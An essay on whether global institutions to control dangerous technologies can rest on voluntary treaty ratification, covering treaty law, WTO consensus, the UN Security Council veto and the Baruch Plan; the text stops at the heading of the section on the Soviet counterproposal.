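# Can global institutions for powerful technologies be built by voluntary ratification among sovereign states?

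## How states come to be bound: ratification, voting and the veto

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments use treaties to settle borders and tariffs, ban weapons and found international organisations such as the United Nations. Since 1945 they have also tried to use treaties to control technologies whose misuse in one country could harm all the others. They started with nuclear energy, moved on to chemical weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in the last few years have turned to the most capable AI systems. There is no world legislature to impose such rules, so each state decides whether to accept a treaty, and the treaty binds only the states that do.

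Voluntary ratification is good enough for many subjects. A convention on road signs, for example, helps the countries that adopt it even if others stay out. But a ban on a weapon or a hazardous line of research may fail if even one state able to pursue it stays out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this problem in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups inside their borders from doing what almost everyone condemns. They also cannot reliably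 solve coordination problems among themselves, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

In two of Bostrom's scenarios, the remedy is global governance. In one, a new weapon favors whichever state strikes first, so each state has a strong incentive to use it even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. Preventing this takes an authority that can ban the weapon everywhere and carry out inspections. In the other, a biotechnology becomes so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. Every state must then police its own population almost perfectly, and Bostrom concludes that even a single state's failure would be unacceptable. He allows more leeway where harm builds up slowly, as with greenhouse gases, because the world can tolerate a few polluters.

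He also doubts that states could wait for a danger to become obvious and then agree. Holdouts, states that refuse or put off joining an agreement that needs them, can delay it by decades, and by the time one agrees, another may have changed its mind. He cites the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility but disarmed only to a limited extent.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers it as one reason for stronger global governance, to be weighed against others. One reason against is that a world authority in the grip of a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He adds that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory provide the governance without a treaty. Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned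 against relying too much on governance. Even if he is right about technology in general, the question about treaties remains as long as there is one technology for which a single capable state outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. The difficulty then depends on how many states can build that technology. If five can, their acceptance matters far more than that of all the other states.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

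The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the treaty that sets out the rules for making treaties. It codified rules that states already treated as binding by custom, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Much of the convention therefore matters even to states that never joined it.

Negotiation ends when the states taking part adopt a text. All of them must consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Vienna conference adopted its own convention by a vote, with 79 states in favour, according to the American Society of International Law's printing of the *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind any state to follow it.

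Governments then sign the treaty. Signing can express consent to be bound if the treaty provides for that, but many treaties have states consent later, by ratifying. Until it ratifies, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, though it can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join.

Many states require some form of domestic approval between signing a treaty and ratifying it, which can give a minority in one country power over an international text. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present and voting must agree, so 34 can stop a treaty when all 100 vote. Opponents may not even need a vote, because the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the treaty then stays before the committee from one Congress to the next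 with no deadline. Senators can also attach reservations, which exclude or modify parts of the treaty for the United States. The President, not the Senate, ratifies treaties, and may decline to do so even after the Senate consents. Arthur Rynearson, in an interview published by the U.S. Senate, described the Senate's consent as a necessary but not a sufficient condition. Presidents can also make executive agreements, which never go to the Senate, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes.

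A state ratifies a treaty to formally accept it as binding, but the treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force. This happens on the terms the treaty sets, usually after a certain number of ratifications. If the treaty sets no terms, every negotiating state must consent first. The Vienna Convention needed 35 ratifications and took from May 1969 to January 1980 to enter into force. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

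Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so two versions of the same treaty can be in force for years. A party may withdraw under the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice.

States outside a treaty, called third states, owe nothing under it unless the parties intend to create an obligation for them and they expressly accept it in writing. A treaty rule can also bind third states by becoming customary law, but custom develops from what states do and regard as binding, so it is a poor tool against the few states that own a technology and reject the rule. Using or threatening force in violation of the UN Charter to obtain a treaty makes the treaty void. The article containing this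 rule mentions only force, not trade restrictions or payments.

### Five points of escape

A state that dislikes a rule can escape it at five points. It can block the text during negotiation, if adoption needs everyone's consent. It can let the others adopt the text but refuse to join. Once a member, it can block decisions the new body needs to make. It can also ignore a decision that went against it, or leave.

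Plans for stronger institutions often focus on the veto, one state's power to block a body's decision, where deadlock is easiest to see. The most famous veto is held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Abolishing a veto does not affect states' separate freedom not to join.

Suppose ten states can build a dangerous machine, and they draft a charter for an agency in which seven votes out of ten bind every member. No single member could block a decision. But a state that expects to be outvoted can decline to ratify the charter, and the agency's decisions then bind only the other nine. The lack of a veto may even be why the state stays out, since a veto would have made membership safe for it. Outside the agency, it may also become a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Economists have built formal models of this choice.

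Treaty law offers little against members that ignore the rules. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach entitles the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. That is a sensible response to a broken tariff deal, but when a treaty is meant to stop a weapon from existing, suspending or ending it releases the violator from the ban it wanted to escape.

### Ways of deciding

Six decision rules recur in international bodies.

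| Rule | What it requires | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every state entitled to decide must agree | The default for adopting a treaty text outside a conference, under the Vienna Convention |
| Consensus | No state present formally objects; nobody votes | Ordinary decisions at the World Trade Organization |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | US Senate votes on amendments to a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service describes them |
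| Qualified majority | A set share above one half, sometimes counted in both states and population | Two thirds of the states voting at a treaty conference |
| Weighted voting | States hold unequal numbers of votes, set by shares, money, population or use | The International Monetary Fund, where a larger financial quota brings more votes |
| Tacit acceptance | A rule change binds each party automatically unless it objects by a deadline, or unless enough parties object | The same principle applied to reservations: twelve months' silence counts as acceptance under the Vienna Convention |

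Unanimity and consensus both give a veto to any state that attends and objects. They differ in that unanimity requires every state's positive agreement, while an absent or silent state cannot block a consensus. Majority voting removes this veto, and a body whose decisions bind members that voted against them is supranational. Tacit acceptance treats a government that does nothing as having agreed, whereas ordinary ratification treats it as having refused.

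### Consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for 166 members and hears their disputes, decides by consensus, which gives every member a veto. Its founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, with one vote per member, but members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in July 1995, and they soon treated that vote as a mistake. In 1999, deadlocked over a new director-general, they still refused to vote for fear of setting a precedent. Robert Wolfe and Peter Ungphakorn, in *On the Rocks* (2025), attribute this reluctance to domestic politics, because a government has to persuade its parliament and public to accept the result, and a law is even less likely to pass at home if other countries have outvoted the government in Geneva. African, Caribbean and Pacific members add that consensus gives every country an equal say regardless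 of its power.

Consensus gives powerful members a veto as well. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has lacked a quorum since December 2019. By early 2025, 130 members wanted to resume appointments, but the United States alone refused, as it had more than eighty times. A government that loses a case can now appeal to a court that cannot hear it, and the ruling never takes effect. The veto over appointments has become a way to ignore judgments, so the points at which states can escape being bound are not independent.

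At the WTO's March 2026 ministerial conference in Cameroon, 129 members asked to add an investment agreement to the organisation's rules. Türkiye dropped its objection, leaving India as the only opponent, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. India argued that adding agreements of this kind could erode the WTO's founding principles and that legal safeguards should come first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. Members also failed to extend a 28-year-old ban on e-commerce tariffs, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). They had made adopting a WTO reform plan conditional on a deal about those tariffs, so the plan went back to Geneva unadopted.

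The WTO reform talks also cover the consensus rule itself. In *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, Vahini Naidu (2026) examined what each proposal would legally require. Australia, the European Union, Britain, China and Switzerland would keep the rule but change how members use it, for example by expecting objectors to give reasons or by treating silence up to a deadline as consent. Treating silence as consent would disadvantage small delegations that cannot follow every meeting. Australia and the EU would also apply a lighter standard to procedural matters. Argentina, the United States, Britain and the EU want an easier route for agreements among only some members. India, the least developed countries and the African group defend the existing text.

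The law on amendment favours the defenders of consensus. Two thirds of the WTO's members can submit an amendment of the consensus rule for acceptance, but it takes effect only when all of them accept it. Three quarters can adopt a binding interpretation, but not one that undermines the amendment procedure. Any state that would lose its veto can therefore block the change. Australia answers that voting is already lawful and that only habit prevents it, while its opponents reply that three-quarters of a century of practice has made consensus the operative rule. On the bare text Australia looks right to me, and even Wolfe and Ungphakorn, who think voting would destroy the WTO, agree that the rules allow it. But members dare not use this power, so it is not much of a remedy.

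Sixty-six WTO members, blocked from adding their agreement on electronic commerce to the organization's rules, announced interim arrangements to bring it into force among themselves. This avoids the veto, but the agreement binds only the states that take part. The WTO's founding agreement also allows a harsher measure. Naidu explains that, for some amendments that change members' rights and obligations, three quarters of the members can decide that a state which does not accept the amendment must withdraw or obtain consent to remain. The threat can work where states value membership, but expelling a holdout from a body meant to restrain a weapon would free it from the rules it objects to.

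In October 2026 the WTO reported that discussions had clearly become more substantive and focused (WTO, 2026). Ungphakorn, in *WTO REFORM* (Trade β Blog, 2026), thought the talks contained many ideas but had little prospect of success, and suspected that members were continuing them until politics allows real progress. Members are aiming for some kind of outcome at the ministerial conference due in 2028.

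### What would count as success

An institution for controlling a dangerous technology succeeds if the states able to build the technology are members, its decisions bind them, and their behaviour changes as a result. A treaty with 150 parties fails if the two leading producers stay out. Decisions bind a powerful state if it must comply even with those it opposed, so a member that can veto whatever it dislikes has accepted very little. Changed behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish, since a state may join because the rules require only what it already planned to do. Its behaviour has to be compared with what it would have done without the rules.

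The WTO has succeeded in attracting major powers as members, including the United States, China and the European Union. Its rulings have become much less binding because a losing government can now appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear cases. Members still follow the rules more than this deadlock suggests. Wolfe and Ungphakorn find that routine scrutiny of trade measures in WTO committees still sustains a considerable amount of trade that complies with the rules.

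## The UN Security Council: five vetoes and decisions that bind everyone else

The United Nations Security Council comes closer than any other body to making rules for every state without asking each one to ratify them. The fifteen-member Council can impose binding obligations on all 193 UN members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* Five members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a decision. The other ten serve two-year terms and have no veto. States created this arrangement through an ordinary treaty, the UN Charter, which they signed and ratified in 1945, many of them after arguing hard against the veto.

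### The bargain at San Francisco

The great powers designed the organisation before they invited anyone else. In 1944 American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington and agreed on most of a text, but not on how the Council would vote. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945. Under their formula, any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide a procedural question. All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A state that was party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully. It could still vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member could veto enforcement against itself.

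Fifty governments met in San Francisco that April to turn the draft into a treaty, and debate on the veto opened in committee on 17 May. Peter Fraser, New Zealand's prime minister, and H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the attack, according to Papers Past's *Veto Powers*, a newspaper dispatch from the next day. New Zealand complained that the formula was unclear and asked the four sponsoring governments which decisions it covered. In *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, Forde and Evatt (1945) told Australia's acting prime minister by cable that only Britain had answered. The British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, said that in his personal opinion no power could veto an inquiry into a dispute.

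The smaller delegations followed up with 22 written questions. A New York Times correspondent, cited in Papers Past's *Discussions at UNCIO*, noticed how much the questions left out. The delegations were apparently ready to let the five permanent members veto armed force, diplomatic sanctions and other coercion. Most of the fight was over the narrower question of whether one power could stop the Council from investigating a dispute and recommending a settlement.

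Papers Past's *Dispute over Veto* reported that Moscow would accept a liberal reading of the Yalta formula but no change to its substance. Moscow then hardened its position. On 1 June the Soviet ambassador told the other sponsors that the veto covered even the discussion of a dispute, Forde and Evatt cabled on 4 June. The United States rejected this, and President Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins took the question to Stalin. A week after the ambassador's statement, the five powers agreed that no Council member could rule out discussion, according to Papers Past's *Veto on Discussion*. The small states won this concession mainly because the United States wanted it too.

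The five held firm on everything else. In a joint statement, the sponsors argued that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace and so could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that the American delegation was still editing the statement on 26 May. American delegates said in committee that without the veto there would be no organisation. Senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates to show what defeating the veto would mean.

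The threat was believable. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and if all 96 senators voted, 33 could keep it out of the UN. The League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, and the Soviets had no great attachment to such bodies. Evatt's amendment to remove the veto from peaceful settlement lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The committee then adopted the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions. A year later, Latin American delegates resented critics' suggestion that some states had abstained under pressure.

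Historians still argue about how firm the great powers' position on the veto was. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) argues that the veto could have turned out differently, since governments debated whether it should exist, how far it should reach and who should hold it. In *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, the political scientist Justin Haner (2026) writes that the United States opposed an absolute veto and conceded it only to secure Soviet membership. That is true of the broadest Soviet version, which covered discussion, but much less convincing about the veto in general, because Connally told the General Assembly in 1946 that Washington regarded great-power unanimity as essential. Because two of the five insisted on the veto, the smaller states could not have a Charter that included both superpowers without accepting it.

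Article 110 also let each of the five stop the Charter from ever taking effect, because it would enter into force only when all five, and a majority of the other signatories, had ratified it. With 51 signatories, that meant the five plus any 24 of the remaining 46, so no single smaller state could block it. The US Senate consented by 89 votes to 2, and the Charter entered into force on 24 October 1945, four months after the signing, according to the United Nations.

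### Consent given once, in advance

The Security Council is unusual because UN members agree, in Article 25 of the Charter, to accept and carry out its decisions. A state consents to this when it ratifies the Charter, and the Council does not have to seek its consent again.

To make a binding decision, the Council usually first finds, under Article 39 in Chapter VII of the Charter, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then chooses measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, or military action under Article 42. Finally, it votes under Article 27(3), which since 1965 has required nine votes out of fifteen with no permanent member against. By long practice, which the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971, a permanent member that abstains does not block the decision. A paragraph of the resolution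 normally creates a duty if the Council "decides" something in it, but not if the Council only "urges" it.

A Council decision binds the 178 members that have no seat that year, as well as any Council member that voted no. Under Article 103, it also overrides their conflicting duties under other treaties. A country that joined the UN in 1960 can therefore come under an obligation that its diplomats never negotiated and its parliament never considered.

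Of the five points at which a state can escape a rule, the Charter closes one to every state except the five permanent members, which can each block a decision alone. Any seven of the fifteen Council members can also block a decision together by withholding their votes. The Charter has no clause on withdrawal, and the one serious attempt to leave, Indonesia's in January 1965, ended with its return the following year. Ignoring a decision is easier. The drafters expected members to place armed forces at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no state ever concluded one, so enforcement depends on what governments volunteer. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons despite Council sanctions.

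The imaginary agency of ten states in the previous section could either give its members a veto or risk losing the ones that expected to be outvoted. The UN Charter combined these options by giving a veto to the states whose absence would have ruined the organisation and putting the others under a form of majority rule. The others joined anyway, partly because they preferred belonging to an organisation with all the great powers in it to staying outside. But by design, the Council cannot bind the most powerful states against their will.

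### Legislating for every state

For more than half a century the Council used its powers mostly on particular crises, such as an invasion, a civil war or a government under sanctions. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 28 September all fifteen members approved Resolution 1373, which named no country and had no end date. It required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and tighten border controls.

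Much of this came from a convention against the financing of terrorism that the General Assembly had adopted in 1999. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. By September 2001, nearly two years later, it had four and bound nobody. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council then made some of the convention's main duties binding on every UN member in a single vote. Few cases allow so direct a comparison between voluntary ratification and a binding Council decision.

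The Council went further with resolution 1540, which it also adopted by 15 votes to none, on 28 April 2004. Investigators had recently exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several governments. The existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt mainly with what states did, and bound only the states that had joined them. Resolution 1540 filled that gap with three duties. States must not support non-state actors (private groups and individuals) that try to obtain such weapons or the means of delivering them. They must pass and enforce laws against those attempts. They must also control the relevant materials at home, including by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

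These duties apply to every UN member, including those that have never joined the weapons treaties. A technology regime would need the same reach in Bostrom's second scenario, where one badly policed country is enough for a catastrophe.

Many governments objected at an open debate six days before the vote. India and others accepted the aim but denied that the Council had the right to pursue it this way. In their view, the Charter lets the Council respond to a specific threat, while general rules of indefinite length belong in treaties that states negotiate and ratify. The Council's 15 members were about to legislate for the other 176 members of the UN. Pakistan, which held an elected seat, also objected that the five permanent members all had nuclear weapons and could veto any attempt to impose similar rules on their own arsenals.

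The sponsors answered that every member had already consented, under Article 25, to decisions of this kind. Article 39 leaves it to the Council to judge what threatens the peace and does not require the threat to come from a named country. The list of measures in Article 41 is open-ended. The sponsors also argued that the matter was urgent, because a new treaty would take years and a smuggler needs only one state without the relevant law. To win over doubters, they added a paragraph stating that the resolution would not alter rights and duties under the existing weapons treaties, and Pakistan then voted for the revised draft.

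The sponsors' answer seems the stronger reading of the Charter, but the objection about power is harder to dismiss. A government that regrets ratifying a treaty can usually withdraw, but it cannot withdraw from resolution 1540. Only the Council can repeal it, and any of the five permanent members can veto the repeal. The lawyer David Caron called this a "reverse veto" in the 1990s, when writing about sanctions with no end date.

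By 2003 every UN member had sent at least one report to the committee that oversees resolution 1373. For resolution 1540, 176 of 193 states had reported by a 2016 review, and the number later passed 180. These reports are weak evidence of control, however. The 1540 committee records which laws a state says it has, offers help and passes on requests for training, but it does not inspect laboratories or ports and cannot punish anyone. Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures and leaves each government to decide what that means. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, and human rights groups accused governments of using the duty to prosecute terrorists as cover for prosecuting opponents.

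Many countries did pass new laws, some of which would probably not exist without the resolutions. It is nearly impossible to know whether these laws have kept weapons out of anyone's hands. Both resolutions were also aimed at private groups that almost every government already wanted to suppress. The Council used the same method in 2014, when resolution 2178 required states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorism. It has never imposed a general rule limiting what the five permanent members may build, and under Article 27(3) it could do so only if none of them vetoed it.

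### Ways round the veto

In 1950 the United States tried to move the Council's work to a body without a veto. The Soviet Union had been boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South that June, which allowed the Council to call for the defence of South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and the decisions stopped. In November the General Assembly responded by adopting the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. Under it, if a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to the peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including the use of force. The Council's vote to call an emergency session of the Assembly is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

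But an Assembly recommendation, unlike a Council decision, binds nobody. Whether a state complies depends heavily on what other pressure it faces, as two crises in the autumn of 1956 show. After Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France vetoed a draft resolution calling on Israel to withdraw, and began their own attack on Egypt the next day. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and the United States refused to support the pound while British troops were in Egypt. Britain and France withdrew within weeks. Around the same time, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly called on it to leave, but the United States had no comparable leverage over it, and Soviet troops stayed. In March 2022, after Russia had vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 states voted in the Assembly to demand a withdrawal, and Russia ignored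 the demand.

Since April 2022, a newer, less demanding procedure initiated by Liechtenstein has required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto and debate it. This had happened fifteen times by November 2026, according to *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe* (Moutawakil, 2026). The state that cast the veto can use the debate to explain itself, but the Assembly does not have to decide anything afterwards.

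One such debate took place on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia had vetoed a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China's delegate blamed the United States for the dispute, the European Union's delegate argued that no state should stop the Council from functioning, and the Assembly's president said that the initiative was no substitute for effective Council action. After each such debate, the president sends the Council a summary. Supporters hope that the embarrassment will discourage vetoes over time, but three of the five permanent members have kept casting them since 2022.

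A Russian veto on 30 October did more damage. It blocked an American draft that would have extended the UN mission in Western Sahara for a year, and the 35-year-old peacekeeping operation went into liquidation. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* recounts that Russia objected that the draft made Morocco's autonomy plan the only basis for negotiations, and proposed a draft of its own. A single veto was enough to end the mission because its mandate had a fixed term. By contrast, the duties in Resolution 1540 have no expiry date, so a veto could block any attempt to repeal them. In a body set up to control a technology, an expiry clause would give every veto holder regular chances to shut the body down, but leaving the clause out would make a mistaken rule almost impossible to remove.

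Gaston argues that the Assembly could preserve some of a lost mission's functions under its own authority. That is plausible for monitoring a ceasefire when the parties cooperate. It is harder to see how the Assembly could impose inspections on a state that refuses them.

### Why the veto protects itself

The obvious remedy is to amend the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members, then ratification by two thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council. It then binds all members, including those that did not ratify it.

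Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, a treaty amendment binds only the parties that accept it, but the UN Charter allows 129 states to change the obligations of the other 64. States accepted this rule when they ratified the Charter in 1945, so voluntary ratification can produce a constitution that a supermajority may later change without the minority's consent. The five permanent members protected themselves from being overruled by requiring that all five ratify any amendment before it takes effect.

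Article 109 offers a second route, a conference to review the whole Charter. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. The ten elected members could supply all nine Council votes. Each state has one vote at the conference, but any change it recommends by a two-thirds majority still needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, supports holding a conference but admits that no procedural device removes this obstacle, and points out that critics who prefer to proceed one amendment at a time face the same veto under Article 108.

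The review clause was part of the original bargain. Haner quotes John Foster Dulles, a member of the American delegation, acknowledging that the promise of a later review had made it possible to get the Charter accepted. Under the Charter, if no review conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven Council members could call one. Haner describes a stronger promise, to hold the conference within ten years, and says the great powers broke it. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should be held "at an appropriate time", and the Council concurred in December, with the Soviet Union voting against. Seventy-one years later, no conference has been held. The smaller states had won the right to ask for a review but lacked the political will to insist on a date.

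The permanent members sometimes ratify changes they dislike. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five ratified the change, which took effect in August 1965. Ryan suggests that they did so because of decolonisation, as dozens of new members wanted seats and a great power that refused them would have lost influence. The five now need the votes of four elected members to pass a resolution, instead of two, but each kept its veto. The 1963 amendment shows that pressure from the wider membership can lead a permanent member to accept a change that leaves its veto intact, but it is poor evidence that the same pressure could make one surrender the veto.

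### Vetoes and reform in late 2026

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, over foreign troops in Lebanon and Syria, according to Security Council Report's *The Veto*. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes of 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026. Vetoes outnumber proposals because two or three permanent members sometimes vote against the same draft.

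| Permanent member | Vetoes to 7 April 2026 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 88 |

The vetoes on Iran and Western Sahara bring the total to at least 323. Other counts differ by a few because they define a veto differently, and the Council on Foreign Relations already had Russia at 162 in August. The UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) counted only public votes on drafts that had enough support to pass otherwise, while some lists include votes on single paragraphs. Sixty of the 320 vetoes blocked applications for UN membership, 51 of them Soviet. No list can include the drafts that governments never put to a vote because they knew a veto was coming, so the totals understate how much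 the veto prevents.

Interest in a conference to review the UN Charter has grown. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for one in November 2024. According to Haner, Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in 2025, and Romania in 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly in September 2026 that the Charter should be reviewed. Haner adds that 148 countries called for UN reform at the Assembly in 2025, but they may not all want a review conference, which would need 129 votes. Ryan bases his case for a conference on what it could do without amending the Charter. It could adopt political declarations, or press the permanent members to follow the seldom-applied rule that a party to a dispute abstains. Some governments fear that it could also reopen old commitments on human rights.

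The separate talks on enlarging the Council have run since 2009 without producing a package. At an Assembly debate on 26 October 2026, India's ambassador, P. Harish, blamed a "disguised, de facto veto", according to Prokerala's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026). A group of states led by Italy, with Pakistan among its members, has insisted on consensus and blocked even the adoption of a draft to negotiate over. India replies that the 2008 resolution behind the talks asks for the widest possible political acceptance, which is a lower bar than consensus. None of the states in the group is a permanent member, but as rivals of the candidates for new seats they have used the procedure to block enlargement, much as individual members have blocked decisions at the WTO.

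Russia's deputy ambassador, Anna Evstigneeva, rejected attempts to describe the veto as a defect and called it a guarantee against new global threats, built in when the UN was founded, according to RAPSI's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026). Russia supports new seats for Asia and Africa but opposes more for the West. First agreements on reform were expected by the end of the year, with meetings due in December, according to Sevryuk and Kostina's *Масса вето* (2026).

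Enlarging the Council might let more states block its decisions. India wants new permanent members to have a veto and maintains that they would be second-class without one (Daily Pioneer, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*). If new members got vetoes, six or more states could block a resolution binding every state, up from five now.

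## The Baruch Plan: a nuclear authority without a veto

In June 1946, less than eight months after the UN Charter entered into force, the United States proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, also proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishing violators. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to dispose of them once the system worked. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949. A present-day campaign for an AI treaty has borrowed the plan's name.

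At first, the Western powers and the Soviet Union both officially supported international control. The American, British and Canadian leaders called for it in November 1945, Stalin agreed in December to a UN commission, and the General Assembly created one on 24 January 1946. The Commission included representatives of every Security Council member and Canada, and it reported to the Council, according to *Atomic Energy Commission*, a summary of its founding resolution.

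### Ownership instead of inspection

James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, needed a position for these talks, so in January 1946 he asked his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee. The committee passed the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency, and their leading scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The resulting paper, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Byrnes published it as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

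The consultants did not believe that inspection alone could enforce a promise not to build bombs. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve the same steps until a late stage. If states could lawfully take those steps, an inspector would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. So the consultants proposed banning states from taking those steps at all. A national uranium mine would then be a violation whatever the government intended, and an inspector would only have to find it.

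A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would do the forbidden work instead. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), it would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, mine and refine the ore, and keep the stocks. It would also build and run the plants that turn ore into material that could be used in bombs, including Hanford and Oak Ridge, which had made the material for the American bombs. The Authority would research atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb.

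Safer work would stay in national or private hands under licence. The consultants had in mind small research reactors, reactors that make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and, some years later, power stations. The Authority would approve the designs, lease out the fuel, and send its engineers to visit. The fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants conceded that a skilled team could undo this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of the episode as a precedent for other technologies, calls denaturing a highly speculative idea that history has not borne out.

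The Authority would have no army, so any country could seize the plants on its own soil. In the chapter on organisation at Atomic Archive, the consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among states in a "strategic balance". If one government seized its share, the others would be warned, would have similar facilities within their own borders, and would have a year or more to prepare before the offender could make enough bombs to affect a war. Host countries would also receive the plants' electricity. The consultants suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but they relied on this balance for safety, not on the Council's power to punish.

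### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946, largely because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and reworked their scheme before he presented it on 14 June. The speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added the element that dominated the later argument, certain punishment. The treaty would fix penalties for five offences:

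- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Baruch said that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", and added that he meant the veto only as it affected atomic energy. On 5 December he submitted a later version, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Under this version, the permanent members would promise in the treaty itself not to use their veto to protect a violator. The Charter's wording would stay the same, and each of the five would bind itself by ratifying this second treaty.

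Baruch was also more favorable to private business than the consultants, who wanted the Authority to do all the mining. He spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under its "dominion", left the form of control to local conditions, and asked for as little interference as possible with existing companies. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry under the Authority's supervision. Baruch also said the United States would stop making bombs once the control system was operating effectively and the punishments were in place. The consultants had not said when it would stop.

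Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium as one of its earliest tasks, and Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of his plan. But the idea came from the consultants, who had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Their gentler plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign geologists just as early.

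### The Soviet counterproposal

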